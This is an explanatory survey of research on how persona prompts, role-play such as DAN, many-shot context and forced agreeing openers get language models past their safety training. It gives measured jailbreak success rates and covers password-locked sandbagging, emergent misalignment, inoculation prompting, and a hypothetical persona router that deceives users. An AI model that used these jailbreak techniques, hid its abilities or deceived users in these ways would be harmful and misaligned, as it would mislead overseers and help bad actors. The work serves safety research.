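# Persona prompts, role-play and many-shot context: how prompts bring back behavior that safety training suppressed in language models

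## How chat models are trained, and what it means to suppress a behavior

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests as a helpful assistant. Part of that training, known as safety training, teaches the model to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or harassment. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are just ordinary text placed before the request.

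Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the company's model Claude 2.0 refused a request for dangerous instructions, even after a handful of invented exchanges in which an assistant answered other harmful questions. The model complied when the researchers put a very large number of such exchanges before the request (they tried up to 256). A description of a character can have a similar effect. A model may refuse a plain request but comply when the prompt tells it to answer as someone without scruples. In both cases, the request and the model's *weights* (the numerical parameters that determine how it responds) stay the same.

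The behavior was therefore still available in some form after training appeared to remove it. Identifying that form requires knowing how developers train chat models.

### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. In symbols, training minimizes the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the token at position i and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it.

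This phase produces a *base model*. Predicting text well takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a story about two colleagues who secretly want the same job, a model needs some representation of what each of them believes and wants. The paper describes a base model as something like an author who can write many characters. A base model can write unpleasant characters too, because the training text contains plenty of unpleasant people.

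A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. If it is given a transcript of a conversation between a person and an assistant that stops where the assistant is due to speak, it is likely to continue with a reply. Marks and colleagues cite an early version of this kind of prompt that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful.

Developers also change the weights, in a phase called *post-training*. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of conversations that show the replies the developer wants. In many pipelines, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores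 them, and the developer adjusts the chat model's weights to make the kind of answer that scores well more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

Safety training uses the same methods, typically with refusals as the right answers to harmful requests. The result can be brittle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) attributes this to training that emphasizes when to refuse, based on the prompt's apparent intent, rather than what makes an answer unsafe. The model can then answer a harmful request that hides its purpose.

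### What goes into a prompt

The model receives a chat as one long text with markers that show who is speaking. The *system* turn usually holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, *user* turns hold the person's messages, and *assistant* turns hold the replies. The model produces its next reply by continuing this text, much as a base model would. It has no separate record of what it said earlier, so assistant turns written by somebody else look the same as its own.

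The 256 invented exchanges exploit this, but an attacker needs a way to insert them. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) note in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the plain form of the attack needs API access, since consumer services such as ChatGPT did not let users insert a made-up history. A *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as some other character, needs no such access because an ordinary user message can contain it.

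The attack also needs a large *context window*, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023, the window was around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By spring 2024, some models accepted a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

The extra room is dangerous because of *in-context learning*, a change in a model's behavior caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A large enough model that is given a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, will translate the next sentence without being told to. Each example is called a *shot*. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in GPT-3, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). Ordinary users rely on in-context learning all the time, so disabling it would make a model much less useful.

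### Measuring what almost never happens

Asking for a behavior many times and counting how often it appears works badly when the behavior is rare. If a harmful answer comes up once in a million tries, a test of 1,000 tries will almost certainly find none. The test will probably also find none if the rate is one in 10,000, so it can miss a hundredfold difference in risk. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the general rule that once a probability falls well below 1/n, a sample of n will nearly always give zero.

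Researchers get around this by reading the probability off the model. They write down a harmful answer in advance, place it after the prompt, and look up the probability that the model gives to each token of it in turn. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole answer. The product is usually a tiny number, so it is easier to take logarithms and add. The natural logarithm of a probability is its *log-probability*, which is never above zero, and reversing the sign gives the *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL:

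NLL = −log P(answer | prompt)

The more likely an answer is, the lower its NLL. A certain answer has an NLL of 0, an answer with probability 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6. The NLLs of successive tokens add up, so ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a total NLL of 6.9, which corresponds to a joint probability of about one in a thousand. When the NLL of a harmful answer falls, the model has become more likely to give that answer.

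If the probability of the rare answer rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, its NLL falls from 13.8 to 9.2. A researcher can see this change before the model has produced a single harmful reply. Anil and colleagues say they use log-probabilities because these show changes in an attack's strength even when its success rate is still very low.

The measure is limited because it tracks one fixed wording, while a model can give the same harmful help in countless others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the same shortcut for most of their experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and acknowledged the trade-off. Scoring a fixed answer takes one pass through the model, but the score may not match the real chance that the model gives useful instructions. Repeated sampling comes closer to that chance but takes far more computation.

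Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge scored the answers, and with so many samples per request, even a low rate of false positives would inflate the 74% and 17.9% figures. The gap is still wide enough that a refusal on the first try is weak evidence about what else a model might produce.

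### Suppressed, removed, or never there

A behavior that a model does not show in ordinary use may be *suppressed*, meaning that training made it rare but a prompt alone can still bring it out. It may be *removed*, meaning that only new training could bring it back. Or the model may never have learned it. A developer who sees only good behavior in tests may wrongly conclude that the bad behavior is gone, when the tests just didn't include a prompt that brings it out. Once the model is public, people will try prompts that no tester thought of.

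Suppression is the easiest of these to show, since one prompt that brings the behavior back is enough, provided the prompt doesn't supply the behavior itself. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) illustrate this condition with translation in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model that translates French words when told to imitate a professional translator already had the ability, but success is much weaker evidence if the prompt contains a French–English dictionary. They also deliberately suppressed abilities by fine-tuning models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester without the password would have seen poor programming, although the model still had the skill.

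Something similar can happen unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, the broad bad behavior that can follow when a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad examples such as insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On the standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. That prompt doesn't ask for bad behavior, so the misalignment must have come from the fine-tuning, where the insecure code examples resembled the prompt. In another run, they tried to repair a model already trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of good chat. This worked much better than mixing the data, but with the same system prompt the model still gave misaligned answers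 0.41% of the time, while GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave none.

Removal is harder to establish. A long search that turns up no working prompt is weak evidence because, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, a hard-to-find one might exist. Better evidence comes from training the model again and checking whether the behavior returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure this separately from the immediate effect of suppression. They first taught GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints toward wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Hints then switched the model to the planted answer on 70.3% of the questions it got right without a hint. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers cut that to 5.9%, but across their experiments, supervised fine-tuning often left bad behavior easy to reactivate with further training.

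The speed of such a return is hard to interpret. If a behavior comes back after 100 steps of fine-tuning, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that truly lacked the behavior would take to learn it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object to relearning speed as a test for this reason. Their own standard requires more than the absence of a working prompt. For example, a model has completely lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights would not have differed in any predictable way had the true year been 1949.

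To test whether unlearning methods erase knowledge or only hide it, researchers applied them to sets of facts that nobody could guess from one another, then retrained the model on four fifths of each set. If the remaining fifth came back, it must still have been in the weights, because the retraining could not have taught it. For knowledge acquired in pre-training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy under every method tested that left other skills largely intact, so most of the information had only been hidden. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more successful result, in which retraining on two of five erased topics for 1,000 steps brought back only 9 of 60 answers on the other three.

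The best evidence that a model never had a behavior is its training history. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove biology text that could bear on weapons and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer are consistently enough to undo earlier safeguards. However, the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one, so a prompt can supply what training left out.

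The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites emerging evidence that filtering training data prevents complex harms, such as help with weapons development, better than it prevents simple ones, such as offensive text. Any model trained on the open web has therefore probably learned to produce insults and threats.

Most of these retraining tests concern knowledge, which consists of separate facts that a tester can split into one set for retraining and another for testing. Willingness to comply is harder to split this way. If a model fine-tuned on some harmful answers then grants other harmful requests, an old disposition may have resurfaced, or the model may have just acquired a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier studies in which a little fine-tuning undid safety training. Prompts don't change the weights, which rules out one kind of new learning, but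 a model could conceivably learn a behavior from 256 examples of it in the prompt.

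## Persona prompts and role-play jailbreaks: what has been measured

A persona prompt usually only describes who should be speaking, without giving examples of harmful answers. Because the model then has no harmful answer to copy, a persona prompt is a cleaner test of suppression than a prompt with 256 sample exchanges.

The best-known persona jailbreaks give the chatbot an unrestricted alter ego. ChatGPT users invented DAN, short for "do anything now", within weeks of the product's release in November 2022. A DAN prompt tells the model to be this character and repeatedly states that the character is free of ChatGPT's rules. Later versions added a false story about a hidden developer mode, or told the model to give two answers, one as ChatGPT and one as the alter ego.

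Other prompts assign a human character who would plausibly agree to help, such as a propagandist for someone who wants propaganda or an embittered tutor for someone who wants to cheat in an exam. These prompts don't have to mention rules, because the character already has reasons to help. A user can also set up a story, a game or a simulated computer in which the harmful material appears as dialogue or a plot detail. Many jailbreaks combine these approaches, and all of them resemble the harmless role-play that many people enjoy, so a filter can't simply block every prompt that assigns a character.

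### The studies of 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters. The original DAN prompt and its close variants made up the earliest and most widespread cluster, which first appeared in their data on January 8, 2023 and stopped spreading that October. Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once.

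The test combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. On average, GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. With the most effective prompt, it answered 99.8%. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the topics included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which GPT-3.5 mostly answered. The effect is clearer on topics it normally refused, such as fraud, where the rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2%, and illegal activity, where it rose from 5.3% to 51.7%. The averages cover 55 prompts of many kinds, so they describe the popular jailbreaks of the time rather than DAN alone.

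With OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average fell to 10.3%. The update seems to have targeted known jailbreak prompts more than the behavior they elicit. The new version refused even simple sums when they followed a familiar jailbreak, and adding typos to 10% of the words raised the success rate of the best prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%. A safeguard that recognizes known jailbreaks would produce this pattern without changing the model's willingness to comply.

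Giving a model a persona also changes how offensive it is. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 with 90 personas, including dictators, journalists, "a good person" and "a bad person", and asked it to say something bad about countries, religions, professions and other targets. They sampled five replies for each combination and kept the highest toxicity score from Perspective API, an automated service that rates text from 0 to 1. With no persona, the model averaged 0.11 and agreed to answer 13% of the time. As "a bad person", it averaged 0.62 and answered 96% of the time.

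The milder personas show that a character doesn't have to be wicked to weaken a model's refusals. "A normal person" scored 0.14 for toxicity, barely above the default, but answered 38% of the time. The businesspeople on the list scored 0.15 and answered 52% of the time. However, taking the worst of five replies inflates all the toxicity scores, and the insults they measure don't give anyone a dangerous ability.

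In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of harms and automated the choice of character. Their method, *persona modulation*, steers a model into a personality that is likely to comply. They listed 43 categories of prohibited content. For each category, GPT-4 wrote a question, proposed five characters who would answer it, and wrote three prompts for each character. The researchers sampled three answers per prompt from each of three models, for a total of 45 answers per category per model. Each set of 45 cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes.

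| Model | Harmful answers, question alone | Harmful answers, with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The researchers developed the attack on GPT-4, but it worked best on Claude 2, which a different company had trained and which had no prior exposure to these prompts. The weakness is therefore not peculiar to one company's training.

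Success rates varied widely by category. Across the three models, the persona prompts produced harmful text in 96.3% of attempts for xenophobia and 80.7% for sexism, but only 10.4% for malware, 3.0% for theft and none for cannibalism. Some practical crimes had high rates, such as insider trading at 71.1%, but it was generally easier to get a model to voice a repugnant opinion than to help with a difficult crime. A person could get more from the method by adjusting the automated attack's intermediate steps and continuing the conversation. GPT-4 gave instructions for making methamphetamine this way. Shah and colleagues estimate that this assisted version takes 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for an attack written entirely by hand.

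### Newer open-weight models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of attack on Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025, to get a baseline for experiments on the models' internal activations. They drew 1,100 pairs of persona prompt and question from Shah and colleagues' dataset, which by their count covers 44 categories of harm. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful with the persona prompt, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone.

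Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. It used nine labels, ranging from flat refusal through related but useless material to information a person could use with little further effort. Its instructions were to ignore any claim that an answer was for educational purposes and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. A human evaluator graded 200 of the same answers and agreed with the judge on 91.6% of them. Errors at that rate could shift the results by several percentage points, but they can't explain a jump from under 5% to over 65%.

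The low baseline needs more careful interpretation, because many of the questions are harmless without the persona. One asks for good ways to reduce overhead costs, which on its own is a request for ordinary business advice. When the prompt told Qwen to play a businessman known for evading tax, it recommended shell companies in low-tax countries. Shah and colleagues' questions are similar. One asks how someone might spread their perspective widely, which is harmful only because of the character.

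A harmless answer to the plain question is therefore not a refusal, and part of the rise comes from the persona changing what the question means. However, the persona prompt didn't mention the shell companies, and other questions in the set are harmful as written, including one about how to carry out a ransomware attack. Testing only questions like that would show more accurately how much the personas reduce refusals.

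Older, standard jailbreaks succeeded much less often on a model of similar age. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried five published attacks, including DAN and a role-play prompt, on versions of Llama-3.1-8B they had fine-tuned for tasks such as school mathematics and legal reasoning. The average success rate was between 6.8% and 12.4%, depending on the training data and method. Developers have had years to train against DAN, whereas an attacker can use a language model to invent a new character for every request. This could explain much of the gap with Lu and colleagues' results, but the questions, models and grading also differed.

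Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that DAN became more effective as supervised fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems went on. Resistance to a well-known persona prompt can evidently weaken without anyone trying to remove it.

### What counts as a harmful answer

All of these rates depend on an automated judge, and small changes to a judge can greatly affect its accuracy. Shen and colleagues used an open model, ChatGLM, to decide whether each response answered the question. With no examples in its prompt, ChatGLM matched human labels only 60.5% of the time, mostly because it counted too many responses as answers. Adding 15 labeled examples raised agreement to 89.8%, and they used that version.

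Shah and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge, which had the opposite fault of undercounting harmful answers. On 300 answers that the researchers labeled by hand, it caught only 66% of the harmful ones, though 91% of those it called harmful were. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound. If the same error rates held throughout, the true average across the three models would have been about 64% instead of the reported 46%.

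That correction assumes that the judge was measuring the right thing. It was instructed to check only whether a text contained any harmful content related to the category, so a rant could count as much as usable instructions. In the category for supporting terrorism, one of the printed examples is a speech that praises extreme beliefs but contains no plan or method. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores whether the information would be hard to find with a search engine. A prompt can also make a model offensive without making it help anyone commit a crime. One that Shen and colleagues tested made GPT-3.5 swear at a user who had asked about joint pain.

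Lu and colleagues' rubric is stricter, since its top grades require information that a person could act on. Even so, some of the persona answers they print are closer to a villain's monologue than to instructions. In one, Gemma plays a sadist and talks at length about power and fear but gives little usable information.

A model trained on novels can be expected to write a convincing villain, so a villain's monologue is only weak evidence that the model can still give dangerous help after safety training. Specific, correct instructions would be much better evidence, but a single percentage that counts both kinds of response doesn't show how often the model gave such instructions.

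The rates measured on these models are a poor guide to how the strongest systems of late 2026 respond to the same prompts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 are long superseded, and the open-weight models had only 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Personas that make a model refuse more

Persona prompts can also strengthen refusals. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested a "Safety Monitor" persona, a prompt of about 150 tokens that describes a specialist in spotting dangerous requests. It raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak prompts, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A version only a few words long produced about half of that gain.

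In one of their examples, the user's message tells Qwen2.5-7B to play a character free of all restrictions. The model normally goes along with this, but it refuses when the system prompt has already made it a safety monitor. Persona prompts can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and one in the system prompt can override one in the user's message.

The evidence is thin because Hu and colleagues used only 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, so the gain amounts to 14 more refusals, and each model judged its own answers by default. The effect also varied between models. In a wider comparison on the same benchmark, a safety persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 19.0% to 29.1% but left Mistral-7B's at 68.4%.

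Two other models refused nothing on JailbreakBench, with or without the persona. Their developer had trained them to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, on data that contained no safety examples. Hu and colleagues conclude that this destroyed the effects of the models' earlier safety training, and that a persona can only amplify behavior that survived. If so, refusal was removed, not just suppressed. That is plausible, but a refusal rate of exactly zero is suspicious. The researchers cut off answers at 256 tokens, and a reasoning model can easily use that many before it starts its reply, so the test may have missed some refusals.

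### Competing objectives

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered an explanation of jailbreaks that doesn't rely on characters. A chat model is trained to continue text in a likely way, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Wei and colleagues call this failure *competing objectives*.

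One simple jailbreak asks for something harmful and tells the model to begin its reply with a friendly phrase of agreement. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so training to follow instructions favors obeying it. Once the reply has begun with agreement, next-token prediction makes a refusal less likely, because text that starts by agreeing to help rarely goes on to decline. Another attack forbids the words and phrases normally used in refusals. Neither prompt assigns the model a character, so it is hard to explain why they work in terms of characters alone.

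The same reasoning applies to DAN. The prompt contains many instructions about how the character must speak, and a refusal would break most of them. Each instruction pushes the model toward complying, however the model represents DAN as a person.

Competing objectives can also explain the effect of the Safety Monitor persona, since the instruction to play that role and the training to refuse both favor the same answer. Hu and colleagues found that the models trained most heavily to follow system prompts tended to gain the most safety from personas. These models also lost the most accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. The study compared only a handful of models, but the pattern fits an explanation based on obedience. It also suggests that training a model to follow its system prompt more closely could make a harmful persona in that prompt more effective.

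The account doesn't explain which objective takes priority. A plain request for help with fraud is also an instruction, yet GPT-3.5 nearly always refused it, so the added role must affect whether the model complies. The amount of instruction can't fully explain that effect. Deshpande and colleagues used the same template for every persona and changed only the name or description, yet GPT-3.5 agreed to answer 17% of the time as "a good person", 52% as a businessperson and 86% as a dictator. With the wording otherwise identical, the difference must come from what the model had learned about those people.

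## Language models as players of characters, and whose behavior a played villain is

A model learns what dictators and businesspeople are like mostly in pre-training. Several writers have concluded that a base model can produce many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. On this view, a persona prompt asks for a different character. The theory makes sense of many jailbreaks, but also makes it harder to say what a jailbreak reveals about the model.

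### Simulators and simulacra

The vocabulary comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture by the pseudonymous researcher janus. Researchers had long pictured advanced AI as an agent with a goal of its own, but GPT-3 didn't fit that description. Given a prompt about a desperate smuggler, it would work out the bribes and border crossings, but it would just as readily write a character with opposite aims or ruin the smuggler's plan for the sake of the story.

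The essay therefore separates the *simulator* (the trained network) from its *simulacra* (the characters and other things it produces text for). It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks without sharing anyone's aims. A model trained only to predict could in principle simulate agents with any goal, at any skill level up to the model's own limit.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only the third type. A simple classifier could identify the author's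 type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

The network had learned to distinguish between authors, and its representation of the author controlled what it wrote. It had no consistent beliefs of its own. Andreas argues that real language models sometimes also represent an author's beliefs and goals and write accordingly, though only partially and with many errors.

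*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies this thinking to chatbots. It compares a chatbot to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line rules some out.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They were writing mainly about base models, and they warned that it was unclear how reinforcement learning affects this account.

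### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues extended the picture to models that have been through post-training. They claim no originality for the general idea, but they state it more exactly than earlier writers did. Their *persona selection model* makes these claims:

- In pre-training, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
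- Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant. Each training example adds weight to the versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply and takes weight away from the others.
- What remains is still a range of possible Assistants, so the prompt can affect which one appears.
- The Assistant's traits are a key determiner of how the finished system behaves.

They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything the system does, that it is the same in every context, or that the model always stays in character. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, which no character in the pre-training text knew.

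Part of the evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to break a network's activations into separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works on the chat model made from it. The same features respond to the Assistant and to characters in stories. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active when the model fails to reveal something it knows and when it reads about people who conceal their thoughts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, artificially activating features for secrecy or sarcasm made the Assistant secretive or sarcastic.

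Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from existing parts, though it did add some new ones. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the chat model, but such features often relate to refusal, the behavior that jailbreaks defeat. They acknowledge that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

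Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, in which it worried about revealing a secret goal. The model continued the reasoning by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded this goal. It more likely came from stories and essays about dangerous AI in the pre-training text. The experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers' opening already stated that it had one and the model only had to name it.

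### Behavior that doesn't look like a character's

Some behavior is hard to attribute to any plausible character. Chat models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly reasoned that it does, but answered no, then apologized and said yes. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that can make a model comply with harmful requests, although nobody would expect an assistant to become more willing to help criminals after reading them.

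Marks and colleagues describe this evidence as complicating and explain it as bad acting. An author who doesn't know a fact can't write a character who knows it, and an actor with contradictory stage directions may give an incoherent performance. They compare the gibberish attack to getting a story's author drunk. Researchers typically choose such strings to make the reply begin with agreement. Once it does, the most plausible Assistant is one that complies. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's explanation of the forced friendly opening leads to the same prediction, so this result doesn't favor either explanation.

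The bad-acting explanation could excuse almost anything. A reader of the essay made a similar complaint about the favorable evidence. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, the reader argued, so the theory's supporters could also have claimed success if training on such code had left a model well behaved. A co-author replied that the model should be compared with itself before the training, and that the code looked deliberately sabotaged. He also pointed to a model that researchers had trained to use archaic bird names, which then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late 19th century. The reader conceded that this result was harder to explain away, but still wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance.

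### Inoculation prompting

If training examples act as evidence about the Assistant's character, changing what an example implies should change what the model learns from it. *Inoculation prompting* changes what examples imply by adding an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without such an instruction, the model picked up both habits. When a system prompt in each training example told the model that it always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals.

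The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious. The models still learned to write insecure code, but when the prompt was removed after training, they showed almost none of the broader bad behavior that such training usually causes.

Marks and colleagues explain this by comparing it to how a child learns to be a bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play. Similarly, inserting a security flaw suggests malice if nobody asked for it, but only obedience if someone did.

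Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompting without referring to characters. In their account, the added prompt makes the unwanted reply likely from the start, so its negative log-likelihood is already low and training changes the model's general behavior less. They found that the prompt had to describe the behavior, since one with similar wording but no mention of flawed code didn't help. Their explanation and the persona selection model both predict this result, so inoculation prompting supports the persona selection model less than it first appears to.

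The school-play comparison fits the model's later behavior less well. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt could bring the misaligned behavior back, and so could innocent prompts of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a variant that marks the bad examples with an invented token. Negating the inoculation prompt often still produced misaligned answers, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. If the model were only inferring the Assistant's character, a statement that the character is good should make bad behavior less likely.

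The model seems to have learned that the behavior belongs in a certain kind of context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived the behavior put the model in internal states close to those the inoculation prompt produced. This closeness predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

Inoculation can therefore suppress a behavior without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when the training replies came from the model itself or included reasoning, but neither change eliminated it. They suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that a seemingly insignificant cue can bring out a completely different character. The persona selection model allows for this because it describes a range of Assistants.

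### Whether the characters are all there is

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's behavior the Assistant explains. The *masked shoggoth* view, at one extreme, takes its name from a popular image of a language model as a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them, so it might one day stop playing it. The *operating system* view, at the other extreme, is that the network runs characters much as a computer runs programs, and any goals belong only to the characters.

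One possibility in between is that post-training creates a simple mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call a router, that switches between characters. They imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob really doesn't know, so the user would be deceived although no character had lied, and an investigator who studied only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

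Researchers can look for something behind the characters by giving a chat model text that isn't formatted as a chat. The model usually responds much like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the markers for user and assistant turns, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. If the network had steady goals of its own, they might show up here, so this is some evidence against the shoggoth view.

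Other results point the other way. In one test, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, a pleasant probability puzzle and one that would help someone poison a city's water, and flips a coin to choose between them. The text stops just before the result, while the user is still speaking. The model gave the puzzle's side of the coin an 88% probability and the other side 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favored the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically put the odds near even. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when asked to continue a document on producing a biological weapon, even when the text had no assistant in it.

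A chat model is therefore more than a neutral predictor that has been told to expect an assistant. People who hold the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, while those who hold the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which view is right.

They do give a reason to expect characters to explain most of it. Pre-training has already taught the model to simulate people who pursue goals, and reusing that ability is probably the simplest way to learn to be an assistant. However, a network can also learn to pursue goals without any human examples, as game-playing systems did in chess and Go. The argument from reuse may become weaker as developers apply more reinforcement learning.

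### Objections from heavily trained models

Some critics think this has already happened. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, called the essay a nice summary of how close observers of language models saw things about two years earlier. He added that it didn't fit character-trained models well, meaning models such as Claude that developers have trained to have a particular personality.

*Simulators* describes characters as temporary and able to vanish when the scene changes, whereas *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* treats the trained character as a semi-permanent part of the system. This second account, based mainly on long experience of talking with language models, places the character in the weights, between a layer of surface reactions and the underlying prediction mechanism. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because one can also describe Claude as a character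 that a simulator has produced so often that it is now very likely to produce it again. This is close to what Marks and colleagues propose.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* discusses an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, who co-authored the persona selection model. Chalmers had argued that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Lindsey asked whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript also realizes Kennedy, and if not, what makes the Assistant different.

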